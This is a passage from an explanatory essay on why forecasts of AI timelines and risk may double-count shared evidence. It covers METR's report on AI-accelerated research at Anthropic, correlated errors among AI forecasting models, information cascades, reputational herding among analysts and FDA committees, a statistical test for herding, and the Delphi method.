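Outsiders can check some of this against public test results. The blogger nostalgebraist pointed out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of short comments kept since 2024, that Anthropic's speed-up in late 2025 also appears in the ordinary public index. But OpenAI's progress had roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced models trained to reason step by step, and Anthropic may have had the same gain a year later. In that case the speed-up is real, but AI doing research is not its main cause, and there is less reason to expect the speed-up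 to reinforce itself. METR itself thought that factors other than AI had probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025.

Outsiders can't test Anthropic's unreleased models, and they have to trust METR about much of the rest. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. When a committee of the British Parliament asked about the redactions, Pip White (2026) replied for the company on 4 December, in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. White wrote that Anthropic would not hand over the missing material, and accepted that this made METR's work hard to verify. White also wrote that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions, but this is not independent confirmation, because Anthropic supplied the data.

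There are some reasons to trust METR anyway. It took no payment from Anthropic, and it had the right to say whether its findings depended on redacted material. It also disagreed with the company in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Still, METR described much of the redacted evidence as open to several interpretations, so another team with the same access might have reached a different conclusion.

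How much METR's report should change a reader's forecast depends on what evidence they have already counted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, was surprised that so many forecasters were surprised, because insiders had been saying loudly for some time that their private information pointed to short timelines. Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times six weeks earlier. Someone who had fully believed these statements had little reason to change their forecast in November, but someone who had dismissed them as marketing had a much better reason, because METR had examined the evidence behind them and, according to Mowshowitz, had not expected a substantial acceleration. Neither reader should count the insiders' statements and METR's report as two independent measurements.

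### AI systems that share their mistakes

Forecasters can now ask several AI systems for a second opinion, but the answers may not be independent. Spiro asked three older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for probabilities on 568 questions whose outcomes were already known. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, so by the formula the three models counted as about 1.2 independent opinions. All three also tended to overestimate the chance of a yes.

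A high correlation alone doesn't prove that the forecasters share a bias. If three forecasters each give a 50% chance of heads for each of a hundred coin tosses, their errors will be perfectly correlated, although none of them has made a mistake. In the same way, events that nobody could have foreseen will push everyone's AGI forecasts off in the same direction, which may account for part of the correlation. Adding forecasters doesn't remove this kind of error either, so the effective number is still correct.

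Other evidence makes shared mistakes more plausible. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports that the errors of 15 small models making rough numerical estimates had correlations between about 0.64 and 0.83, depending on the measure. The questions had known answers, so uncertainty about the future can't explain the result. Models from the same family were not distinguishably more alike than models from different families. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) cites a study of more than 300 models in which the larger and more accurate ones had the most strongly correlated errors, even when different companies built them. Switching to a better model from another company may therefore add less independence than a forecaster expects.

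A model whose forecasts differ from the others' can improve a team's forecasts more than a slightly more accurate model would. In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) tested five newer models on 113 forecasting questions and looked for the best team of five forecasts. Grok 4 ranked third by itself, but removing it hurt the team more than removing any other model, because its forecasts were less like the rest. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro were nearly interchangeable. Aitchison and colleagues work for a company that builds forecasting systems, and they treat the ranking as more reliable than the exact scores.

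It isn't clear whether AI systems have made human forecasts more alike. Spiro looked at 179 questions that were open on the forecasting site Metaculus both before and after ChatGPT's release. The human forecasts moved towards the AI models' answers, but they also moved towards the truth. After allowing for this, Spiro found no significant influence from AI. The test had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated, so the result is weak evidence that AI had no influence.

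### Counting sources instead of people

Readers can avoid much of this double counting if forecasters give two estimates, one they would have given before deferring to anyone and one they hold after considering other people's views. The second is usually the better guide for the forecaster's own decisions, but someone combining many forecasts needs the first to avoid counting a famous forecaster's opinion again with every follower.

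The next step is to group the forecasts by their main source. Suppose twelve people forecast AGI. Seven rely on METR's report and say 2028, three rely on a survey of researchers and say 2045, and two rely on the history of earlier technologies and say 2040. The average of all twelve is 2034. If we instead count each group once, the average is 2038. Equal weights are only a starting point, since METR's report may be much better evidence than the survey. But the report's weight should depend on its quality, not on how many people have read it.

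Asking forecasters whom they defer to works only as well as they know where their opinions came from. A commenter on *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* argued that people often think technical reasons persuaded them when they really deferred to whoever gave those reasons, and Clarke admitted to often doing this. It is therefore better to ask which measurement or model would change a person's forecast most if it turned out to be wrong than to ask only for names, and to group people who give the same answer. Forecasters can also write down a number before they read other forecasts or ask a chatbot, because it is very hard to reconstruct an independent opinion afterwards.

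## How to recognise an information cascade

In an information cascade, people choosing one after another rationally ignore their own evidence and copy earlier choices, so later agreement adds no information. Experts can therefore come to share an opinion for poor reasons even if all of them are honest, reason perfectly and start with their own evidence. Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, and Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, arrived at the idea independently.

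In Banerjee's example, retold by Eyster and Rabin (2010), everyone starts out 51% confident that restaurant A is better than restaurant B. Each diner also has a private tip, and all the tips are equally reliable. The first diner's tip favours A, so she goes there. The second diner's tip favours B, but the two tips cancel out, leaving him 51% confident in A, so he goes there too. Everyone after them does the same, even if all the later tips favour B.

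### Why a lead of two is enough

The model of Bikhchandani and colleagues starts with two equally likely answers. Suppose experts must say in turn whether AGI will arrive by 2035. Each has a private signal, which is evidence the others cannot see directly, and it points to the right answer 70% of the time. The experts hear the earlier answers but not the reasons for them. Anyone who finds yes and no equally likely tosses a coin.

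Maria goes first and has only her own signal, so she gives the answer it points to. If she says yes, everyone knows her signal pointed to yes, and the chance that yes is right rises to 70%.

Tom goes next. He says yes if his signal also points to yes, and tosses a coin if it points to no, because it then cancels Maria's. He therefore says yes 85% of the time if yes is right (70% plus half of 30%) and 65% of the time if it is wrong (30% plus half of 70%). His yes has a likelihood ratio of only 0.85 ÷ 0.65, or about 1.3, because it may reflect a coin toss. Maria's has a ratio of 0.7 ÷ 0.3, or about 2.3. Multiplying the unrounded ratios gives a combined ratio of about 3.05 for the two answers.

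Priya answers next. If her signal points to no, it lowers the odds in favour of yes from 3.05 to about 1.3, a probability of 57%, so she still says yes. She would also have said yes if it had pointed to yes, so nobody can infer her signal from her answer. The fourth expert is in the same position as Priya and says yes too, as does every expert after that.

If Tom had disagreed with Maria, their signals would have cancelled out and Priya would have relied on her own, as Maria did. The process restarts after each pair that disagrees, until one answer leads by two. The chance that this happens by the second person is 79%, and the chance that it still hasn't happened after ten people is about 1 in 2,400.

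The cascade can easily settle on the wrong answer. If yes is right, Maria and Tom both say yes with probability 0.7 × 0.85 = 0.595, and both say no with probability 0.3 × 0.65 = 0.195. Otherwise the next pair faces the same chances. The probability that everyone ends up wrong is therefore 0.195 ÷ (0.595 + 0.195), or about 25%. For signals that are right with probability *p*, the general formula is:

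chance of a correct cascade = *p*(*p* + 1) ÷ (2 × (1 − *p* + *p*²))

An expert who ignored everyone else would be right 70% of the time, and hearing earlier answers, however many, adds only about five points. A majority vote of eleven experts who each reported their own signal would be right 92% of the time.

A slightly better-informed first speaker makes the outcome worse. If Maria's signal is right 71% of the time and everyone else's is right 70% of the time, her evidence outweighs Tom's, so he copies her instead of tossing a coin. Everyone else copies her too, and the consensus is right 71% of the time instead of 75%. According to *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), judges in the ancient Hebrew high court voted from most junior to most senior, which reduces this kind of influence. Discussions of AI timelines often happen in the opposite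 order, with many people hearing a famous forecaster's date before working out their own.

### Ten signals or ten followers

Someone who hears ten experts say yes, with nobody disagreeing, should draw very different conclusions depending on what the experts had heard before they answered:

| Experts who all said yes | Likelihood ratio if they answered independently | Likelihood ratio if each heard the earlier answers |
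| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 2 | 5.4 | 3.05 |
| 3 | 12.7 | 3.05 |
| 5 | 69 | 3.05 |
| 10 | about 4,800 | 3.05 |

A reader who started at 10% should go to 99.8% if the ten answers were independent, but only to 25% if they came from a cascade, which is less than two independent experts would justify.

The cascade is still some evidence, since it is right three times out of four. When a reader discovers one, it helps to examine what the first few people knew.

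### What stops a cascade

The model requires coarse public choices, such as yes or no. If the experts state probabilities instead, Maria says 70%, and Tom says either 84% or 50%, depending on his signal. If Tom says 84%, Priya says 93% when her signal agrees and 70% when it does not. Listeners can infer each speaker's signal from the number, so the evidence keeps accumulating. In Ho Lee showed in 1993 that wrong cascades always arise when people choose from a limited list of options, but that a continuous range of choices usually prevents them.

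Adding a few more options may not help. Bikhchandani and colleagues consider people who can choose only 0, ½ or 1 and whose penalty is the square of their error. Someone whose signal is right 70% of the time does best to choose ½, because the expected penalty is 0.25 instead of 0.30. That choice reveals nothing about their signal, so the next person also chooses ½, as does everyone after them. A whole profession could likewise answer "maybe" about AI risk forever, even if its members together had enough evidence to settle the question. Five options work much better than three at this level of accuracy, but if the signals are right only 51% of the time, even 49 options are no improvement. Survey respondents who round their answers to 5%, 10% or 50% partly recreate this problem.

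Banerjee's formal model is an exception to Lee's result. People in it can name any number, but only the exact right answer earns a reward, so copying someone who may have it is better than slightly adjusting their number. Forecasters could be similarly tempted to copy each other if their audience cared only about who had named the right year.

A cascade also requires that the experts' reasons be hidden. If Priya had added that her own signal pointed to no and that she was only following the others, the next expert could have counted her signal. If everyone shared their signals, the group would eventually settle on the right answer.

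Very strong private evidence can also break a cascade. An expert who spoke late and whose signal was right 95% of the time would follow it even if it contradicted Maria and Tom, and others would infer that the expert had unusual evidence. Lones Smith and Peter Sørensen showed in 2000 that people eventually learn the truth if there is always some chance of an arbitrarily strong signal, and that they may never learn it if signal strength has a limit. But learning can be very slow. If gathering private evidence takes even a little time or money, people eventually stop doing it, and few people who quote an AI timeline have built their own forecasting model.

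New public evidence can break a cascade however many people have joined it. In this example, everyone knows that the consensus rests on Maria's and Tom's answers, so even after a million yeses, a contrary public report that was right only 57% of the time would be enough to make people consult their own signals again. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculate that when signals are right 75% of the time, the thousandth person is in a correct cascade 81% of the time without public signals. An average of one public signal per thousand people raises this to 86%, and an average of ten raises it to 98%.

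Even a suspicion that the facts have changed can reverse a cascade. In one example, there is a 5% chance that the right answer changes after the hundredth person, and the chance that the prevailing opinion then reverses is more than 9%. Old cascades should therefore be hard to sustain in a field that changes as fast as AI.

People in the basic model also know the order in which everyone spoke, although a running tally of yeses and noes would be enough. An outsider who sees only a list of experts cannot tell who led and who followed, and so cannot calculate how much evidence their agreement provides.

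### Followers who count copies as evidence

Nobody in a rational cascade should be very confident. In the example, even a follower whose own signal agrees with the consensus should be only 88% sure. So if AI experts are almost certain about a date or a catastrophe, they must either have better evidence than the followers in the example or have made a mistake.

Eyster and Rabin describe a mistake that could make people who follow a crowd overconfident. Their naive followers treat each earlier choice as if it reflected only that person's own evidence, because they fail to think through how the crowd influenced it. When they see 100 people go to restaurant A one after another, they conclude that 100 private tips favoured it, while a rational observer would infer about two. In the example above, a naive follower who hears ten yeses uses the ratio of 4,800, when the correct ratio is about 3.

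Publishing exact probabilities does not solve this problem. Suppose Tom's probability combines his own signal with Maria's. If Priya treats Maria's and Tom's numbers as independent, she counts Maria's signal twice. If the next person makes the same mistake with all three numbers, they count Maria's signal four times, and by the tenth person it counts 256 times. If Maria's signal happened to be misleading, even a lot of later evidence may not correct the error.

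In simulations of Eyster and Rabin's main example, where everyone states an exact belief, naive followers became completely confident of the wrong answer 11% of the time, whereas rational people always reach the truth eventually. Naive followers can also do worse on average than if they had never seen anyone else's choice, which cannot happen to rational people.

### Cascades in the laboratory

Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt published the best-known test in 1997. They secretly chose one of two urns. One held two balls marked *a* and one marked *b*, and the other held one *a* and two *b*s. Six participants took turns looking at a ball from the chosen urn in private and then announcing which urn they thought it was. Each earned money for a correct guess. In the main version, a cascade formed in 41 of the 56 rounds in which the early guesses made one possible.

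This is weaker support for the theory than it looks, because participants whose own ball agrees with the earlier guesses will go along with them whether they reason perfectly or just trust their own ball. Huck and Oechssler (1999), in *Informational cascades in the laboratory*, ran an experiment to tell these explanations apart. They found little support for perfect reasoning, and the simple rule "follow your own signal" explained their data much better.

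Georg Weizsäcker's 2010 meta-study pooled many information cascade experiments and found that people follow others too little when their own signal disagrees. When the other participants' choices were the better guide, people went against their own signal only 44% of the time. They went against it more than half the time only when there was at least a 68% chance that it was misleading, although any chance above 50% should have been enough.

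The bias is probably smaller than that. Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012) point out in *Do We Follow Others when We Should?* that Weizsäcker used the draws that happened to occur to estimate how reliable the signals were, but the participants knew the true odds. Using the true odds and a slightly different set of 30,683 decisions by 2,948 people, they estimated the two figures at 60% and 61%. People followed their own signal 92% of the time when it was the better guide.

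People who stubbornly follow their own signal in these experiments lose a little money, but they help everyone who comes after them. If Tom and everyone in his position trusted their own signal instead of tossing a coin, the final consensus in the example would be right 84% of the time instead of 75%. The laboratory results therefore suggest that real agreement often reflects more evidence than the model implies.

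These experimental results may not apply to AI experts. Participants usually have signals of similar and known quality, and none of them is famous. A young researcher who thinks that Hinton understands AI far better than they do may defer to him much more readily. Bikhchandani and colleagues also cite contrary field evidence. Financial professionals at the Chicago Board of Trade followed other people's mistakes instead of their own signals, and transplant patients refused good kidneys because earlier patients in the queue had turned them down.

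### Signs of a cascade in AI forecasts

A group can agree because of a cascade, because of pressure to conform, or because its members have all seen strong evidence. These explanations make different predictions:

| What to check | Cascade | Pressure to conform | Strong shared evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reasons that late adopters give | Other people's views | Other people's views, or borrowed arguments | The evidence |
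| Anonymous and public answers | Match | Differ | Match |
| Modest news against the view | Many people reconsider | Few people say they have changed their mind | Few people change their mind |
| Groups that cannot observe each other | May settle on different answers | May settle on different answers | Reach similar answers |

Many people in the AI safety community cite other people as a reason for their views. In *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you’re deferring to*, Clarke suspected that many timelines came from about ten people and that others were counting those timelines as independent. The survey that accompanied the post did not ask when people had adopted their views, so it cannot show whether late adopters defer more than early ones.

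People who changed their minds more recently have often had better reasons. The AI Futures Project's forecasters said they revised their forecasts in November 2026 mainly because of METR's measurements, and some Google employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* said the models themselves had surprised them.

*Anonymous answers.* A gap between private and public answers is a sign of pressure, though it is often taken as a sign of a cascade. Priya would answer yes even in a secret ballot, because she sincerely thinks yes is more likely. A better test for a cascade is to compare her estimates before and after she defers to others, since a large gap would show that she is following them.

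Nobody has run either comparison on a representative sample of AI insiders. Coxon's claim that senior people hide their fear from the press is some evidence of pressure to sound calm, but not that alarm spread through a cascade.

*Small news.* This test is easy to misread. Bikhchandani and colleagues describe a possible broken cascade in a New Mexico village, where the share of farmers growing a new hybrid corn rose from nothing in 1945 to 60% in 1947, then fell to 3% in 1949. But the villagers had eaten the corn and decided it tasted worse, so they had plenty of new evidence.

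AI timelines have also moved quickly, but the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 before the 2023 survey was not clearly minor news, and neither was METR's November 2026 report.

Beliefs about extinction have hardly looked fragile. The two camps in Karger's project expected even the best short-run question to resolve almost none of their disagreement. This is little evidence for a cascade on either side, though loyalty or very different starting assumptions could make people just as reluctant to change their minds.

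Bikhchandani and colleagues cite an experiment in which people downloading music could see what others in their own group had chosen. Songs that became popular in one group were often unpopular in another. A cascade among AI experts could likewise produce different answers in separate communities.

The gap between AI safety leaders and conference authors on extinction is consistent with a cascade, but selection into the field explains it at least as well. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts and superforecasters gave similar median years for AGI. Their agreement would be good evidence against a cascade if the two groups had never heard each other's views, but they probably read much of the same news.

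### Whether "cascade" is the right word

AI timeline forecasts mostly don't meet the conditions for an information cascade. Leading forecasters publish probabilities for many different years, along with the models behind them, and revise them often. A cascade should also produce near-unanimity, but respondents to the 2023 survey gave dates that were decades apart. Timelines are more vulnerable to the double counting that Eyster and Rabin describe, in which people naively treat earlier forecasts as independent, because several published dates may already incorporate Cotra's.

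Beliefs about catastrophe fit the pattern of a cascade somewhat better. People publish long arguments about the danger but rarely explain why they put the probability at 10% rather than 2%, so others see the number but little of the evidence behind it, which is one of the conditions for a cascade. Some of the conference authors who had barely thought about the subject may have repeated a figure they had heard. But many leading safety researchers were worried years before the warnings of 2026, and the wide disagreement about risk rules out a single cascade across the field.

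Scepticism could spread in the same way. A researcher who sees respected colleagues dismiss extinction as science fiction may reasonably decide not to look into it, and the next researcher then sees that decision too. Most of the experts in Field's survey did not know what instrumental convergence was, so at least some of those who dismissed the danger had not examined a central argument for it. They may have followed their colleagues, or they may just have thought the danger unlikely from the start.

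The closest match to the model is a public act such as signing *Pacing the Frontier*, because signing is a yes-or-no choice, people could see some famous names, and few signatories left comments. But it is at least as plausible that earlier signatures made signing safer, whether or not anyone learned from them. Organisers of a future statement could reduce both effects by keeping all names secret until a closing date and then publishing them together.

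## Herding among professional forecasters and expert committees

Herding means moving a stated forecast towards other people's forecasts for any reason. People in an information cascade herd while sincerely believing what they say. In reputational herding, people agree in public but privately think something else, because a mistake harms their reputation less if their colleagues made it too. Economists have studied reputational herding mostly in finance, where professionals publish thousands of forecasts and soon learn whether they were right.

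### Being wrong in company

Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, argued that managers who worry about their reputations may copy other managers' investments and ignore what they know themselves. The model's key assumption, according to Moreno de Barreda's lecture slides *Reputational Herding* (2011), is that smart people all see part of the same truth, while the others see unrelated noise. Two smart people will therefore tend to agree, even when something unforeseeable makes them both wrong.

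Suppose Lena and then Omar forecast whether a company's profits will rise. Their employer thinks each of them has an even chance of being an able forecaster. Able forecasters all see the same clue, which is right 75% of the time, and the rest are only guessing. If the employer takes both forecasts at face value, its opinion of Omar will depend on the result like this:

| Result | Chance that Omar is able |
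| --- | --- |
| Both were right | 64% |
| Only Omar was right | 50% |
| Both were wrong | 50% |
| Only Omar was wrong | 17% |

If Lena predicts that profits will rise and Omar's own evidence suggests they will fall, agreeing with her leaves him at 64% or 50%, while contradicting her leaves him at 50% or 17%. He can't do better by contradicting her, even if he turns out to be right. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in a comment on *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that this kind of herding doesn't require the assumption about shared clues, except in degenerate cases.

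A forecaster can herd even without colleagues to copy, by moving towards what the public already believes. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006) explain why in *The strategy of professional forecasting*. Suppose the public expects the economy to grow by 2%, an economist's research points to 4%, and the two are equally reliable. The honest forecast is 3%. An audience that expects honesty will infer from this forecast that the research pointed to 4%. But the economist expects growth of about 3%, and would look better informed if the audience believed the research had pointed to 3%. Publishing a forecast of 2.5% would create that impression.

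Shading forecasts towards 2% stops working once the audience expects it. In the model, forecasters then stop doing it but give less precise forecasts, so the audience still loses information.

Contests that reward only the best forecast have the opposite effect. If growth turns out to be close to 2%, many entrants will have predicted that and will be competing for the same prize. An entrant who predicts an unusual figure is less likely to be right but will have fewer rivals if it happens, so the economist might publish 3.5%. Reputation can therefore push forecasts together or apart, depending on what the audience rewards.

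### Careers and bold forecasts

Stock analysts, who forecast companies' earnings, have good reason to fear standing out early in their careers. Hong, Kubik and Solomon (2000), in *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts*, found that inexperienced analysts were more likely than experienced ones to lose their jobs over inaccurate forecasts, and also over bold ones, even after allowing for accuracy. Inexperienced analysts stayed closer to the consensus, published later and revised more often, as Hong and colleagues expected given those incentives. Some of this could be good sense, since a person who knows less should give more weight to other people's forecasts, but that wouldn't explain why employers punished boldness itself.

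Economists who forecast growth and inflation may become bolder with age. Lamont's *Macroeconomics Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters* found that economists in a *Business Week* survey made more radical forecasts as they became older and more established, and that their accuracy got significantly worse. Stark's *Macroeconomic Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters in the Survey of Professional Forecasters* (1997) repeated the analysis on a survey run by the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia and got results that contradicted Lamont's. Stark suggests that a difference in survey method may explain the conflict. One difference that could matter is that the Philadelphia survey doesn't reveal who made which forecast, so economists can't become famous for bold forecasts they make in it.

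### Agreement that grows without new evidence

In *Copycats and Common Swings*, Gallo, Granger and Jeon (2002) found that economists who could see the previous round of each other's forecasts tended to move their next ones toward that round's average. Gallo and colleagues warn that such a group can converge on the wrong value, and that the spread of its forecasts is then a poor measure of uncertainty.

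Suppose forecasts of growth range from 1% to 5% and average 3%, and each month every forecaster moves halfway to the previous month's average. After three months the forecasts range only from 2.75% to 3.25%, although nobody has learned anything new about growth. If growth turns out to be 1%, the average is as wrong as it was at the start, but it looks more certain because the range is one-eighth as wide. AI timelines could converge over a year for the same reason, so a reader needs to know what evidence arrived in that year.

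Forecasters can move towards the average without imitating each other. If a forecast was unusually high partly by chance, the next one will tend to be lower, even if the forecaster never looks at anyone else's. Allayioti and Garratt, in *Herding in the foreign exchange market*, show that estimates of herding depend heavily on the test used. Their data run to 2024 and cover nine currencies, with about 40–50 forecasters for each. When they compared forecasters' revisions with the latest average, 86% of cases suggested herding. When they used an older average, which forecasters would certainly have been able to see, the figure fell to 44%. A different test, based on forecast errors, found herding in only about 18% of cases and the reverse in 31%.

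Most of these currency forecasters predicted poorly, however independent they were. At horizons of up to six months, more than 90% of them did worse than a forecast of no change in the exchange rate.

### Voting one at a time

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks committees of outside experts to vote on questions such as whether a new drug is safe and effective. Members used to vote aloud, one after another. The agency proposed simultaneous voting to keep members from influencing each other, as The Gray Sheet reported in *FDA Proposes Changes To Advisory Committee Voting Procedures*. Urfalino and Costa (2010) report in *Public and Oral Voting in FDA's Advisory Committees* that the reform came in 2007 and kept the votes public.

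Newham and Midjord (2019), in *Do Expert Panelists Herd?*, used more than ten thousand votes from before and after the switch from sequential voting to estimate how much herding there had been. They found that unanimous votes became rarer after the switch. In a later count by other researchers, about 45% of questions got unanimous votes under sequential voting, compared with 26% afterward. The drugs under review also changed over the years, so the fall alone doesn't prove that members had been following each other.

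Their statistical model suggests that about half of the members were willing to vote against their own assessment if earlier votes pointed the other way, and that 9% of sequential votes were cast for that reason. On a committee of ten, that is about one vote per question. Changing one vote can make a 9–1 result unanimous, which sounds much more certain, but it will rarely reverse a decision. The votes alone can't fully explain why members followed earlier ones. Some may have feared standing out, while others may have thought their colleagues knew more.

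Temporary members herded more than regular ones. Maisel-Campbell, Schlessinger and colleagues (2022), in *Voting behavior during FDA Medical Device Advisory Committee panel meetings*, similarly found that experienced and talkative members of the FDA's device panels were more likely to vote against the majority.

*Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior* examined a panel on heart devices between 1997 and 2005 and found that members who spoke later were more likely to end up in the minority, even when everyone voted at once. If late speakers simply followed early ones, they should have been in the minority less often. But the study left out unanimous votes, where herding would be most complete. Early speakers may also have won over enough colleagues to form a majority, leaving late speakers who disagreed in the minority.

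Keeping experts apart altogether would probably be a mistake. In *Innovation Adoption by Committee*, Canen and Iaryczower (2024) estimate that discussion makes FDA committees significantly more accurate. A committee can discuss a question and still have everyone vote at the same time.

### A test for herding

Two popular signs of herding are unreliable. One is that forecasts cluster together, which also happens when honest forecasters have the same information. The other is that forecasts vary less than outcomes. Ottaviani and Sørensen point out that this is true of any honest forecasts based on imperfect information, because nobody can forecast the surprises that affect outcomes.

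Bernhardt, Campello and Kutsoati (2006), in *Who herds?*, devised a better test. An honest forecast is equally likely to be too high or too low, whatever the consensus was when the forecaster published it. Suppose the consensus is 40 and a forecaster privately expects 50. If the forecaster publishes 45 to be safe, that figure is probably too low. If the forecaster exaggerates and publishes 60, it is probably too high. The test therefore measures how often the outcome falls on the same side of the forecast as the consensus. This should happen half the time for an honest forecaster, less often for a herder and more often for an exaggerator.

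Here are ten invented forecasts of the scores that AI systems will get on ten different tests:

| Consensus | Forecast | Actual score | Score on the consensus side of the forecast? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40 | 50 | 45 | Yes |
| 60 | 70 | 75 | No |
| 30 | 45 | 38 | Yes |
| 55 | 60 | 68 | No |
| 70 | 75 | 82 | No |
| 50 | 40 | 47 | Yes |
| 65 | 55 | 70 | Yes |
| 35 | 25 | 20 | No |
| 80 | 70 | 78 | Yes |
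| 45 | 40 | 52 | Yes |

The first five forecasts were above the consensus, and the score fell on the consensus side of two of them, or 40%. The other five were below it, and the score fell on the consensus side of four, or 80%. The test statistic, called *S*, is the average of the two shares:

*S* = (0.4 + 0.8) ÷ 2 = 0.6

A value below 0.5 suggests herding, and a value above 0.5 suggests anti-herding, which means moving a stated forecast away from the consensus.

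Averaging the two shares matters because AI did better than forecast on seven of the ten tests. A shared surprise like that lowers the first share and raises the second, and averaging largely cancels out the two effects. But ten forecasts are far too few to draw a conclusion from. Ten honest forecasts would give six or more yeses 38% of the time, while a hundred independent ones would give sixty or more only about 3% of the time.

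Bernhardt and colleagues found that professional analysts anti-herd, meaning that they move their forecasts too far from the consensus in the direction of their own information. Naujoks, Aretz and colleagues (2008) repeated the test on German forecasts from 1994 to 2005 in *Do German security analysts herd?*, which describes the earlier sample as American earnings forecasts from 1989 to 2001. About 60% of the German forecasts were either above both the consensus and the actual earnings or below both. Analysts anti-herded even on the young technology companies of Germany's Neuer Markt during the internet bubble, when many people assumed they were copying each other.

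In *Housing Starts in Canada, Japan, and the United States*, Pierdzioch, Rülke and Stadtmann (2012) found the same pattern in more than 20,000 forecasts of housing construction in those three countries. In Canada and the United States, forecasts were less accurate when anti-herding was stronger.

Studies disagree about whether analysts herd. In *Experts’ earning forecasts*, Guedj and Bouchaud (2004) report pronounced herding in earnings forecasts from 1987 to 2004, especially in the early 1990s and during the internet bubble. The disagreement may come from differences in method, since Naujoks and colleagues argue that most earlier tests could mistake shared information or a shared surprise for herding.

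Jegadeesh and Kim (2010), in *Do Analysts Herd?*, looked at recommendations to buy or sell shares. They found that prices moved more when an analyst's new recommendation went away from the consensus than when it went towards it, as if investors knew that analysts herd. This need not conflict with the earnings results. An analyst who wants to stand out slightly can raise an earnings forecast by a few cents, but can't make a "buy" recommendation slightly different from other analysts' "buy" recommendations.

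Tight agreement alone doesn't show that experts have herded, and a wide spread doesn't show that they are independent, because some may be exaggerating their differences. *S* doesn't distinguish forecasters who exaggerate on purpose from those who sincerely overrate their own research, since both end up too far from the consensus. It also doesn't detect forecasters who defer to each other sensibly and report the result honestly. Their *S* would be 0.5 even if a thousand of their forecasts together held no more information than ten independent ones.

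### What carries over to AI

Junior researchers, like new analysts, depend on the good opinion of senior colleagues. If the evidence from analysts applies to researchers, a junior researcher's agreement with the boss deserves less weight than a senior researcher's, and a junior researcher's open disagreement deserves more. The pressure to agree with colleagues could make the same person sound more alarmed on a safety team and less alarmed in a university department where people find talk of extinction embarrassing.

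The model in *Unpacking the Conditions of Reputational Herding* predicts that people with a high reputation herd less, partly because a bad outcome does them less damage. Hinton and LeCun, who disagree about extinction, can therefore both say what they think. But Lamont's established economists made bold and inaccurate forecasts, so freedom from pressure doesn't guarantee good judgement. Public attention also works rather like a winner-take-all contest. If AGI arrives in 2027, the few people who named that year will be celebrated, but if it arrives in 2040, each of the hundreds who named that year will get little credit. A critic who says that AGI will never come has a similar incentive to stand out.

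Who speaks first matters most when people answer publicly and in turn. Temporary members of an FDA committee who had heard the regular members vote, and Anthropic's employees after Amodei had signed *Pacing the Frontier*, may have felt similar pressure to agree. Conference authors who fill in the AI Impacts survey answer separately, and their employers don't see their answers. Reputational herding should therefore be weak in that survey, though respondents may still have picked up their opinions from colleagues.

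Scoring may be the biggest difference between forecasts of AI risk and forecasts in finance. An analyst's employer can compare a forecast with actual earnings within a year or so. Nobody can do this for a forecast of extinction by 2100, so an audience can only judge it by whether it sounds sensible, which usually means close to what the audience already thinks. That would favour herding, but a forecaster who will never be scored can also exaggerate without penalty. We can't tell from Ottaviani and Sørensen's models which effect is stronger, because in those models everyone eventually sees the outcome.

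Researchers could run the Bernhardt test on short-term forecasts of AI capabilities, such as benchmark scores a year ahead. The LEAP panel would suit this, because many of its short-term questions will have clear answers. The test would need many separate questions, however many people answered each one. If a hundred experts forecast a single score and the actual score matched the consensus exactly, every expert who had departed from the consensus would appear to have exaggerated.

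Fast progress can also make the test misleading. Naujoks and colleagues warn that forecasters who mostly repeat the latest known figure can look like herders even if they ignore everyone else. The same test can mislead if forecasts influence the result, for example because a developer works towards the score experts expect.

The test is useless for forecasts of extinction. As long as humanity survives, the outcome counts as 0%. Every forecast above the consensus was too high, so the first share is 100%. Every positive forecast below the consensus was also too high, and the second share counts only those that were too low, so it is 0%. The average of the two shares is 0.5 whether the experts were honest, herded or exaggerated.

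A survey could still measure how reputation changes what experts say about extinction. The organisers could show every expert the group's previous median and tell a random half that their new answers will appear under their names. If the named answers were closer to that median than the anonymous ones, reputation would be making experts agree more, and if they were further away, it would be making them agree less.

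## What Delphi panels and structured debate do to disagreement

In the Delphi method, a panel of experts gives anonymous estimates in several rounds. After each round, the experts see a summary of the others' answers and reasons and may revise their own. Dalkey and Helmer (1963), in *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts*, describe the method's aim as "the most reliable opinion consensus" of a group.

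The first Delphi panel, in the early 1950s, asked seven experts how many Hiroshima-sized atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to cripple the United States. According to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*, their answers ranged from 50 to 5,000 in the first round and from 167 to 360 in the last. The highest answer went from a hundred times the lowest to about twice the lowest. Nobody knows which answer was right, so the experiment showed that Delphi can produce agreement but not that it makes experts more accurate.

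### The rounds and their purpose

Helmer-Hirschberg (1967), in *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions*, describes a version with four questionnaires. A panel that used it to forecast the arrival of AGI would work roughly like this:

1. Each expert names a year without knowing what the others think.
2. The organisers report the median and the interquartile range, which contains the middle half of the answers. Everyone may revise, and the organisers ask anyone still outside the range to explain why.
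3. The panel sees the new figures and the explanations, and members may revise again or criticise what they have read.
4. The panel sees the criticisms and gives its final answers. The median of these is the group's forecast.

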